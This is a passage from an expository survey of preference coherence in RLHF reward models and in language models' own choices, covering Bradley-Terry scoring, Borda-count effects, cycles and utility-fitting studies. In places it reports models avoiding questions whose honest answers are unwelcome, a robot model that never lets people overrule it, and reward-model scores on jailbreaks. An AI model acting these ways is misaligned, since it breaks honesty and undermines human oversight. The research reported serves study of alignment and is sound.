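Armstrong and Mindermann similarly divide a person into an inner reward and a planner around it, and show that an observer can't find the right division from behaviour. Infante and colleagues raise the further possibility that no division is right. An assistant with good normative assumptions would find the right division if there is one, but otherwise it would be supplying a preference where the person had none.

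*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends reconstructing a person's preferences without assuming an inner agent. It appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how the person reasons. On this view, the corrected preferences are a standard for judging the person's actual ones and need not exist anywhere in the mind. This answers the psychological objection well, but it doesn't settle which correction to make, since conflicting preferences can usually be made consistent in several ways. For example, a circle of preferences among five gambles can be broken in five places.

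### Asking people what they want

Maya could just tell the observer that she wants to exercise. A commenter on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* made a similar point about people in general when Wei Dai asked what a simple robot "actually wants". The commenter argued that people differ from the robot because we can ask them what they want. They can answer that they aren't sure, or that they would defer to a wiser version of themselves. On this view, the way to learn someone's preferences is to ask whatever part of them can consider the question, rather than extrapolate from what they do without thinking.

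People's explanations of their own behavior add evidence about what they want. Someone who says "I keep meaning to start tomorrow" is more likely to be procrastinating than lazy. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) applies this idea to machines, which ask people for targeted explanations to repair rewards inferred from demonstrations.

But speaking is also behaviour, so it is part of the policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. A planner that reverses Maya's desires can reverse her reports of them too. To learn from her answer, the observer still needs the normative assumption that she knows what she wants and is trying to tell the truth about it. Nearly everyone makes this assumption, and it is much more natural than most.

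Asking people what they want also fails in familiar ways. Their accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions, so an interviewer may get different answers from Maya on different days. Another commenter imagined a robot that gives a thoughtful speech about wanting to make babies happy and help people out of burning buildings, then breaks down when someone asks it to clarify. A similar robot finishes its speech and goes back to shooting at blue. People's answers usually match their behaviour better than that, but Maya can sincerely say that she wants to exercise and still spend the evening on the sofa. An assistant then has to decide how much weight to give what she says against what she does, and asking her again only gives it another statement to weigh.

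## Training AI on human choices that no single function fits

Companies that build chatbots usually show people, called labellers, two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then turns many labellers' judgements into a single score for every possible answer. No set of scores can reproduce all the labellers' preferences if those preferences run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), change with the context or leave some pairs of answers unranked.

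### One score for each answer

The scores come from a reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a number. Its training relies on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which the probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

where r(A) and r(B) are the scores. This is the formula for noisily rational choice again, with two options and one unit of noise. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' actual judgements as probable as possible. The company then trains the chatbot to give answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from how it answered before.

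Suppose a third of the judgements follow each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, as in the mixture model of Jim's adviser. Labellers then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A 67% of the time each. The formula predicts 67% only if the preferred answer scores 0.69 points more than the other. A would have to score 0.69 more than B, B 0.69 more than C, and C 0.69 more than A, which is impossible because A would then score about two points more than itself. The reward model fits the judgements best by giving all three answers the same score, which predicts 50% for every pair. Training the chatbot on these scores doesn't favour any of the three answers, so it keeps giving them in the same proportions as before.

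Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use the same percentages to show that a cycle matters only if the reward model can distinguish the answers. If it represents A and C identically, it gives them the same score whatever the labellers think. More detailed representations lose less information but expose more cycles that no score can fit. In experiments that included ratings of jokes and sushi, the total error was often smallest at an intermediate level of detail. Extra detail can't make the best possible scores worse, since a reward model need not use it, so this result presumably depends on how the researchers fitted the scores.

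*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of possible answers grows. A chatbot can answer most prompts in a vast number of ways, so we should expect some cycles. But a cycle among three poor answers does little harm if a good answer beats all of them.

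### What the score leaves out

Hidden context, like cycles, can make a single score go wrong. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term for anything that affects a judgement but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the labeller is, what day it is, a lapse of attention, or whether the labeller was told to choose the more helpful answer or the less harmful one.

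They prove that standard training then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs picked at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. If an answer's average win rate differs from the one its score predicts, moving the score to close the gap improves the fit, so the two rates match at the best fit. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate, so the answers that win most often on average get the highest scores.

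*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Across all pairs of colours, red gets 7 votes, blue 6 and green 2, so training favours red, although three of the five people like blue best. *Jackpot!* calls this counterintuitive, but red is a reasonable compromise because nobody ranks it last. If green is removed, however, blue beats red by three votes to two. This change of winner is harder to defend, because nobody ranked green first. All five people have consistent rankings, but the scores trained on their votes violate menu consistency. A company could therefore change which answer wins by changing which other answers it includes in the comparisons.

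*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that if everyone prefers one answer to another, Borda count is guaranteed to rank the preferred answer higher. However, Borda count doesn't always follow the majority.

A model trained on people's choices can also go wrong by following the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot that can mention Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80% of its users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility when it mentions the grants, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grants raises average utility by 1.2 units per user, but 80% of users prefer the answer that leaves them out. More comparisons wouldn't help, because each one shows which answer someone prefers but not by how much. They prove that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always rank answers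 by average utility. They also warn against giving more weight to strong preferences, since it could be dangerous to cater to the people with the most extreme ones.

Borda count also gives labellers a reason to lie. If the three people who like blue best claim to prefer green to red, blue gets 6 votes, green 5 and red 4, and blue wins. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a method by Kleine Buening and colleagues that takes the median of several fitted models, which makes lying much less useful. *Algorithmic Impact* focuses on a different rule, which follows one labeller picked at random. Nobody can gain by lying under that rule, but it ignores the other labellers' preferences.

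### Disagreement between people and inconsistency within one person

The judgements in the example with A, B and C could come from three groups of labellers, each with a stable ranking. They could also come from one labeller whose ranking changes from day to day, or from one with cyclic preferences who makes a mistake a third of the time. A reward model trained on the pooled judgements can't distinguish these cases, because its input doesn't include who made each judgement or when.

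If there are three groups with different preferences, the company can give each group the answer it prefers or choose a voting rule, and nobody needs correcting. If one labeller's ranking depends on the purpose of the answer, the chatbot should find out the purpose. If the labeller's preferences really are circular, no ranking fits them. To tell these cases apart, the company would have to record who made each judgement and ask some labellers the same questions again.

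Ordinary carelessness is less of a problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, standard training ranks the answers by their average utility. This no longer holds if some answers are harder to judge than others. In one of their simulations, the options are numbers between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 is worth its own number. An option of 0.8 or more is equally likely to be worth twice its number or nothing, so its average value is still its number. Option 0.9 is better on average than option 0.7, but 0.7 beats a random rival about 80% of the time and 0.9 only 50%, so standard training gives 0.7 the higher score. A chatbot's answer might be like option 0.9 if it is excellent when correct and useless when wrong, and labellers can't check which it is.

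### When labellers have to pick one

Labellers may also have no preference between two answers. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that labelling tasks hide this by forcing people to choose. They consider a person with two utility functions and no fixed exchange rate between them. When forced to choose, the person weighs the two functions against each other, using weights that vary a little from one choice to the next.

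Suppose the two functions measure accuracy and kindness, and the weight on accuracy averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If one answer is 3 units more accurate and 2 units kinder, the person picks it practically every time. If it is 3 units more accurate but 2 units less kind, its average advantage is 0.5 units, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the person picks it about 84% of the time. A standard reward model treats the other 16% of choices as mistakes, although the person has made none.

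Benavoli and colleagues connect this to whether a robot will let people overrule it. In their model, a robot that is certain of a person's utilities and believes the person makes random mistakes never does better by letting that person decide. Forced comparisons can make a rational person look like someone who makes random mistakes. The researchers conclude that the current alignment procedure is "flawed from the start".

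That conclusion is stronger than the result supports. The argument assumes that people combine their objectives with randomly varying weights, and the researchers tested it on simulated preferences, not on labellers. It also requires the robot to be certain of the person's utilities, and designers can avoid that certainty without changing how they collect comparisons. Letting labellers say "neither is better" would still be an improvement, but some would mean that they couldn't tell the answers apart, and others that the answers were good in different ways. Asking them again after noticeably improving one answer could help to separate these cases. Labellers should prefer the improved answer if the two were nearly equal, but they may still have no preference if the answers were good in different ways, just as Selten's firm had no preference between B and either version of A.

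### Asking a language model what the user would pay

Some assistants have users describe what they want in ordinary language instead of comparing options. The assistant then asks a language model how much the user would pay for each option. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether any single utility function could reproduce the model's answers.

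They asked for the most the user would pay for an item, such as a flight, or gave two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the offers equally attractive. Suppose the model's answers to the first kind of question are that the user would pay up to $420 for flight X, which costs $360, and up to $480 for flight Y, which costs $400. X is then $60 below the user's limit and Y is $80 below, so the price of Y could rise by $20 before the offers were equal. If the model's answer to the second kind of question is that Y would have to be $30 cheaper, no pair of values for the flights fits all its answers. The assistant would recommend Y based on the first kind of question and X based on the second.

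The study covered flights, apartments and hotels, with three descriptions of a user's preferences for each. The researchers put 300 questions to six language models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen 3.6 27B and GPT-OSS 120B) and asked each question 15 times so that random variation would largely average out. They could reject a single utility function for each of the nine descriptions in five of the models, and for four of the nine in Qwen.

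The best-fitting values still missed the average replies by 2% to 6% of the typical price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels. The larger errors for hotels may come from the design of those questions, which used only three rooms at three prices. The two kinds of question gave significantly different results in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, but clearly favoured different offers in only 2% to 13%.

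An assistant that relied on these replies would therefore usually recommend the same flight whichever way it asked, but would be much less reliable about how much better that flight was. Ford and colleagues didn't put the questions to people, who might be just as inconsistent, since the Las Vegas gamblers also gave prices that conflicted with their choices. The results don't show that the users themselves lack a single ranking, because a language model could describe a consistent person inconsistently.

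### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. In the simpler version of their method, the reward model learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and predicts

P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is one point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of judgements will favour A. If both are 2, it predicts 64%. A wide range suggests that labellers disagree about an answer or judge it by different standards. This version still can't represent a cycle, because the answer with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Another version learns a probability for each of several score levels.

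The researchers tested both on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which labellers judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They checked how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The cautious versions in the table score each answer by the bottom 1% of its range.

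| Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Helpfulness judgements predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, all data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Score levels, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The method also detected that the dataset mixed two standards, although it wasn't given this information. In the version with means and standard deviations, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

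The cautious rule, not the ranges, protected against jailbreaks. Without it, both new models did worse than the standard one, scoring the harmful answer higher about 31% of the time. But the rule also counts against any answer that some labellers strongly dislike, however much others need it. The test measured only how the reward models scored answers, not how a chatbot trained on those scores would behave.

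### Letting preferences run in a circle

Another approach drops the assumption that preferences are transitive. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) represents each answer with an arrow instead of a number. In the simplest version, all the arrows have the same length and lie in a plane, and the logarithm of the odds that A beats B is λ sin θ, where θ is the angle from A's arrow to B's and λ is a scaling factor. Three arrows at 120 degrees to one another form a cycle. With λ at 0.8, each answer beats the next 67% of the time, which fits the example with A, B and C exactly.

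Zhang and colleagues tested this on cycles they built from existing ratings of chatbot answers. Their model predicted every preference correctly, while standard reward models got between 50% and 63% right. A single score can get at most two of the three pairs right in a cycle of three answers, so 63% is close to the maximum.

This shows that the model can learn a cycle if there is one, but not how often labellers' preferences contain cycles. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the model raised accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small language model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one. Chatbots trained with it also gave longer answers. After three rounds of training, they won more comparisons against GPT-4-turbo than chatbots trained with a standard reward model in all four setups, but they did worse in all four after a correction for length.

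A model made only of arrows may also fail to represent an answer that beats every member of a complicated cycle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, therefore add an ordinary score to the arrows. With the larger language model, the standard reward model scored 70.1% on RewardBench 2, a later version of the test, and the hybrid scored 71.0%. They also report better chatbots with the hybrid, even after the correction for length. But RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a model can pick the best of four answers, so its results are weak evidence about cases where no answer is best.

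If preferences form a cycle, there may be no top answer for a chatbot to aim for. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a method called Nash learning, which instead looks for a policy that labellers would prefer to any other policy at least half the time. In the example with A, B and C, that policy gives each answer a third of the time. In the example with five people and three colours, it always picks blue.

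*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that Nash learning has the best possible worst-case guarantee on average utility, and reports worse results for RLHF. But users may not like random answers, and the answer a large majority prefers still wins, so a chatbot trained this way still wouldn't mention Pell Grants. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that such methods make the voting rule more explicit, but some of this work is not yet settled practice.

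### Keeping several objectives apart

Benavoli and colleagues propose a method that lets people answer "both" when choosing between two options and learns a separate utility function for each objective. If someone chooses one option, the method infers that that option is better on every objective. If they choose both, it infers that each is better on at least one objective. In a simulated example with two objectives, the method recovered the general shape of both functions from 100 choices.

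This approach represents gaps in a person's preferences instead of treating them as noise. But the assistant must learn more from the same number of choices, so the researchers expect it to be less certain and to leave more decisions to the person. It also cannot choose between an accurate answer and a kind one unless someone supplies a rule. Huang and colleagues point out that existing reward models with several dimensions usually combine them into one number in the end, which again assumes that preferences are transitive.

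One possible rule is to rank the objectives in strict order of priority. Benavoli and colleagues recommend this for shutdown instructions, so that no amount of useful work could justify ignoring an instruction to shut down. Such a ranking is complete and transitive but violates the continuity axiom. They acknowledge that strict priority works badly for vaguer rules under uncertainty. For example, a robot that gave absolute priority to not killing anyone could never drive a car, because driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident.

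### Standards in place of preferences

Some researchers think preferences are the wrong target for AI alignment. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that some values have no common scale. It proposes aligning an AI system with standards that suit its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. People already judge professionals by the standards of their roles. For example, a pharmacist should check whether two drugs are dangerous together even if the customer is in a hurry, and people can see why without a full ranking of what the customer wants.

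Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want models to represent the reasons behind a choice as well as the choice itself. When somebody puts their career before their relationships, the choice looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. Edelman and colleagues don't think written principles for chatbots solve this, because these need not include any account of what values are or how they relate to each other. In their example of a better system, a user asks an assistant about health, and the assistant works out that the user means vitality and joy, not living as long as possible.

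These proposals address a weakness of comparisons, which record what people choose but not why. But they are the least tested of the alternatives. Edelman and colleagues describe their approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Standards can conflict, as when an honest answer is unkind, and people who disagree about values may also disagree about the standards. Trainers must then decide which of two answers follows the standards better, and if they turn those decisions into scores, they have a reward model again.

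AI alignment research still usually relies on human preferences. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. Their sample probably exaggerates how dominant preferences are in the field, because they started from four influential works on learning from human feedback and collected later papers that cited them.

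### How well a single score works

The best defence of the single score is that it only has to rank good answers above bad ones often enough to train a useful chatbot, even if it doesn't reproduce every judgement. With the larger language model, replacing the score with arrows made almost no difference on RewardBench 2, and using both raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. The experiments on transitivity also found that most people's choices are compatible with consistent rankings, at least when the options aren't designed to produce a cycle.

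RLHF may also follow majorities better than the Borda result suggests. Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF follows majority preferences when only one person labels each pair.

Scores also take little computation. Ranking 16 answers takes 16 scores, but a model that reads two answers at a time would need 120 comparisons to cover every pair. This is a good reason to prefer scores to such a model, but not to arrows, which also need only one calculation per answer.

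The defence is weakest when the people who lose out are a minority with a lot at stake, or when the data mix different standards. A company that knows about such a split can often deal with it and keep the single score. It can train separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, though it must then decide how to weigh them. It can also add the missing context to the reward model's input, so that an answer about Pell Grants scores differently for low-income and high-income students. But the company would first have to notice that income mattered, and the chatbot would have to ask students about it or guess.

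## Whether language models have a single utility function

A reward model ranks a chatbot's possible answers to a prompt, but this doesn't settle whether the finished chatbot has its own ranking of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty. Researchers study this much as psychologists study people, by offering language models pairs of options and checking whether one utility function fits their choices.

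### Choices among 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, drew up 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", "You become a fry cook at McDonald's" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Language models often choose an option because of its position, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers.

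The researchers then fitted a random utility model like the one Siththaranjan and colleagues used for labellers, with a mean utility and a standard deviation for each outcome. Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some of them, concentrating on outcomes with similar estimated utilities and few earlier comparisons. They tested the fitted utilities on choices they had not used in the fitting.

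The predictions were more accurate for more capable models, which also gave firmer answers. The share of groups of three outcomes that formed a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models. Choosing between each pair by coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of three choices are cycles.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the models treated lotteries as expected utility theory requires. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its outcomes, even when the models had to estimate the odds themselves, such as the odds that a Democrat wins the 2028 presidential election. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

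A simple statistical tool called a linear probe could also estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. In larger models, these estimates predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This is some evidence that these models represent how good an outcome is, but it doesn't show that they use that representation when they choose.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny this when asked directly. They conclude that "value systems have already emerged in AIs".

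### Choosing a task and then doing it

When a language model says it would like an object, such as a kayak, it never receives it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. The tasks included 200 Quora-style questions and 180 pieces of professional work.

The models had clear preferences. They avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, and were estimated to choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven. Given a choice between a short task and one twice as long, they chose the short version more often for tedious work, such as converting Roman numerals, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors.

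On the Quora-style questions, cycles became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. But some models mostly picked the option in a particular position. Among the other 14, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was −0.43, which could be chance (p = 0.13). For professional work, the correlation without such models was only −0.25 (p = 0.42).

Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all 20 models because a model that chooses by position is inconsistent whatever the reason. That fairly describes the model's behaviour, but some of the improvement in these figures may come from capable models being less influenced by position rather than from having more orderly values.

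### The scores a model computes

A language model computes numbers that work like utilities. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and scores every token it could write next. It then picks one exactly as a random utility model would, as Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. This is the formula for noisily rational choice, and a setting called temperature controls the amount of noise. If a model has to answer "A" or "B", the gap between the two scores measures how strongly it prefers one to the other.

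Within a single prompt, these scores always form a ranking, but they rank the letters "A" and "B" in that prompt. The model has a stable preference only if the same option scores equally well when its letter or the other options change.

Buchanan and Foster tested this in 12 models with investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation. Every model preferred a portfolio with a higher return and less risk to one that was worse on both. Cycles were rare once the researchers averaged over both orders of each pair. Four models had no cycles among the groups of three portfolios that could show one, and Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest rate, at 14%.

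A simple utility function, V = μ − β(σ² + μ²), also described most of the choices well. Here μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation (both in per cent) and β measures aversion to risk. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%. Qwen 3 8B, with a β of 0.003, should prefer the second portfolio, while Ministral 3 8B, with a β of 0.011, should prefer the first.

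Irrelevant details also affected the choices. When both options were the same portfolio, GPT-4o chose the same letter more than 99% of the time. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than the other two changed the odds of choosing one of those two over the other. The average value on the researchers' index corresponds to a change in these odds by a factor of about 15 for Gemma 4 31B and by about 17% for Llama 3.1 8B.

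Suppose the odds in favour of a portfolio fall by a factor of 15. If they started at 100 to 1, the model still picks that portfolio about 87% of the time, but if they started at 3 to 1, it picks the other one five times out of six. This explains how a model can rank most portfolios consistently and still violate menu consistency when two of them are close.

### Improving an option step by step

Utilities fitted to a fixed list of outcomes may not extend to other outcomes. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by making the outcomes gradually better or worse. If a model prefers A to B, and prefers an improved version, A+, to A, it should also prefer A+ to B. If it picks B over A+, its preferences form a cycle.

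Researchers took 100 outcomes from an earlier study and used seven versions of each, from worst to best, with the original in the middle. For example, a generator might range from poor to excellent quality. They had the model choose between every version and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. The model should have chosen each better version at least as often as the one before it. Across 16 model configurations, this held for 59.5% of the sequences on average, ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%.

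The table shows the models that the researchers tested both with reasoning, where the model writes out its thoughts before it answers, and without it.

| Model | Sequences with no reversal, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
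| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it. Larger models did not always do better, since the full GPT-5.4 did worse than Mini in both columns. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time on average.

The test is strict, because a dip at any of the six steps counts as a failure. If each step independently had an 8% chance of a dip, only 61% of sequences would pass. The average result is therefore compatible with models that respond correctly to more than nine improvements in ten. Ajayi and colleagues found that the choices tended to follow the order of the versions, and that a version's place in that order helped predict held-out choices.

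The test can also be too lenient. A model that rejects all seven versions every time passes, because its rate of choosing them never falls. Claude Opus 4.6, which also wrote the versions, had rates that hardly changed from the worst version to the best, and this may explain part of its high score. The lowest score, 10.1%, went to a base version of GLM-4.5 that the researchers scored by its exact probabilities. These almost never tie, so even a tiny dip counted against it. The scores are a poor guide to which model has the most coherent values, but the reversals are hard to dismiss as chance, because the researchers used a temperature of 0, at which a model mostly repeats its answers.

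### Several rankings inside one model

A model's inconsistencies might come from noise around one ranking, or from several rankings used at different times. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tried to distinguish these explanations. They asked seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, to compare cities by population, isotopes by half-life and jokes by how funny they are. In a fourth task, taken from the Moral Machine experiment, the models chose which of two people a runaway car should hit. Each task had 50 items, and the researchers asked about every pair in four wordings and both orders.

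Their test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, it must choose x over z at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. If it makes them 70% and 80% of the time, for example, it must choose x over z at least 80% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity would require only 50%. The stronger condition makes sense if every item has one score and the same amount of noise, because x's lead over z is then at least as large as either of the other two leads, and a larger lead should be easier to see.

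Chawla and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets for each case to estimate how large the violations would be if each model had a single ranking of this kind. The real violations were significantly larger in nearly all cases. They remained when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time, so they did not come from pooling different prompts. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

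The researchers conclude that no single ranking with independent, identically distributed noise can explain the choices. That doesn't rule out the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, in which some outcomes are noisier than others. Suppose A has a mean utility of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, while B and C have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.3. Under their formula, A beats B 69% of the time, B beats C 99% and A beats C 84%. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least 99% of the time, so this agent violates it despite having a single ranking. But uneven noise can't explain the cycle with the athlete, because under that formula the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Majority cycles like this one are therefore better evidence against a single ranking than violations of strong stochastic transitivity.

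As an alternative, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture model with up to five rankings, in which some answers can also be coin tosses. The effective number of rankings depends on how often the model uses each one. Two rankings used equally often count as 2, while a 90% to 10% split counts as about 1.4. An asterisk in the table marks an estimate that the fitting procedure did not determine precisely.

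| | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | Populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Humans | 2.6 | | | |

One ranking was enough in eight of the 28 cases, including three of the four tasks for Gemma 4 31B. When the researchers held back some pairs and predicted them from the rest, the mixture usually did at least as well as a single ranking. Its gains were largest on the Moral Machine and half-lives.

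The human figure of 2.6 comes from many people's answers. In 59% of cases they followed a ranking that protects children and pregnant women, and in 26% one that protects high-status people such as doctors and executives. Each person could still have had a single ranking, so the human figure may measure disagreement between people, whereas the figures for models measure variation within one system.

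The exact numbers are uncertain. In simulated data, the method worked well with up to four rankings but less well with five, so the values near 5 are rough. Correlated noise could also be mistaken for several rankings. Where the method found only one ranking, as for Gemma 4 31B on the Moral Machine, the mixture doesn't explain the significant violations that remained.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

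Having several rankings does not necessarily mean a model has several sets of values, since models also ranked cities by size in several ways, and that question has a right answer. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it 41st in its most common ranking and third in two others, which it used a combined 41% of the time.

An error like this has a consistent part and an inconsistent part, which Brighton and Gigerenzer's formula measures separately as bias and variance. Suppose a model ranks Denver third 41% of the time and 41st otherwise. Its average answer is about 25th, six places below the correct rank of 19th. Its average squared error is about 390, but only 41 of that comes from the average being wrong, and the rest comes from switching between answers. A model that always said 41st would have a squared error of 484, all of it from bias.

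Asking a model the same question many times and averaging its answers would remove most of the error if its mistakes vary randomly, but would not help if it makes the same mistake every time. The same distinction applies to values. Repeated questions would quickly expose a model that reliably prefers something bad, but a short test could easily miss one that prefers it only now and then.

### Preferred outcomes as incentives

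People usually work harder for things they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do too. They first fitted utilities for seven models in four areas: political policies, saving people of different religions, saving people of different countries, and saving animals of different species. The utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, and never less than 88.9%.

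The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. A panel of three language models compared the two texts without seeing the promise. The researchers ran 8,400 of these comparisons and then tried other changes to the prompt.

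| Change to the prompt | Share of comparisons won by the changed version |
|---|---|
| Promise a high-ranked outcome, not a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Add an appeal to perform well | 76.8% |
| Say "world-class" writer, not "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promise to fund a harmful cause, not nothing | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The promise didn't improve the work for any combination of model and task, whereas the appeal to perform well improved it in 25 of 28. Larger differences in utility had no effect either, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a prompt with nothing at stake.

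The appeal improved the models' work, so they hadn't already been doing their best. In this they differ from a conscientious translator, who might care more about one charity than another and still translate equally well for both. Harmful causes made the models' work worse, so they also didn't ignore what the prompt said about consequences, although the researchers chose causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid. The models may still not have taken the promised donations seriously.

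A preference may affect what a model recommends without affecting how hard it works. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks.

### Why the studies disagree

The outcomes in the pairs that Mazeika and colleagues held back already had utilities fitted from other pairs, whereas the improved and worsened versions in the study by Ajayi and colleagues had no fitted utilities. A model's choices can fit a stable utility for each item on a list without following a general standard that also covers similar items.

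The rate of cycles depends as much on the list of options as on whoever is choosing. Three outcomes drawn at random from the 500 may include an asteroid strike, which almost any ranking puts last, so even a fairly noisy model is unlikely to produce a cycle among them. Jokes are much closer in value. Tversky also found fewer cycles when he changed the spacing of his gambles.

Averaging a model's answers across prompts can hide how much they depend on the way the question is asked. Suppose a model always picks x when x comes first and picks it 20% of the time when x comes second. Averaged over the two orders, it picks x 60% of the time, which looks like a mild preference for x even though its answer depends mostly on the order. Averaging is the right way to test whether the model favours x apart from the effect of order, but a user normally asks once, in one order, and the average doesn't show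 how likely the model is to pick x in that order.

Size may explain some of the disagreement. Cycles fell below 1% only in the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested. The models in the study of mixtures were fairly small by current standards, with between 7 and 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). But size can't explain why GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.4 Mini. Companies often train small models to imitate larger ones, so comparing models of different sizes no longer isolates the effect of scale. Developers have released stronger models since these studies, and the trend may or may not continue in them.

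### From choices to conduct

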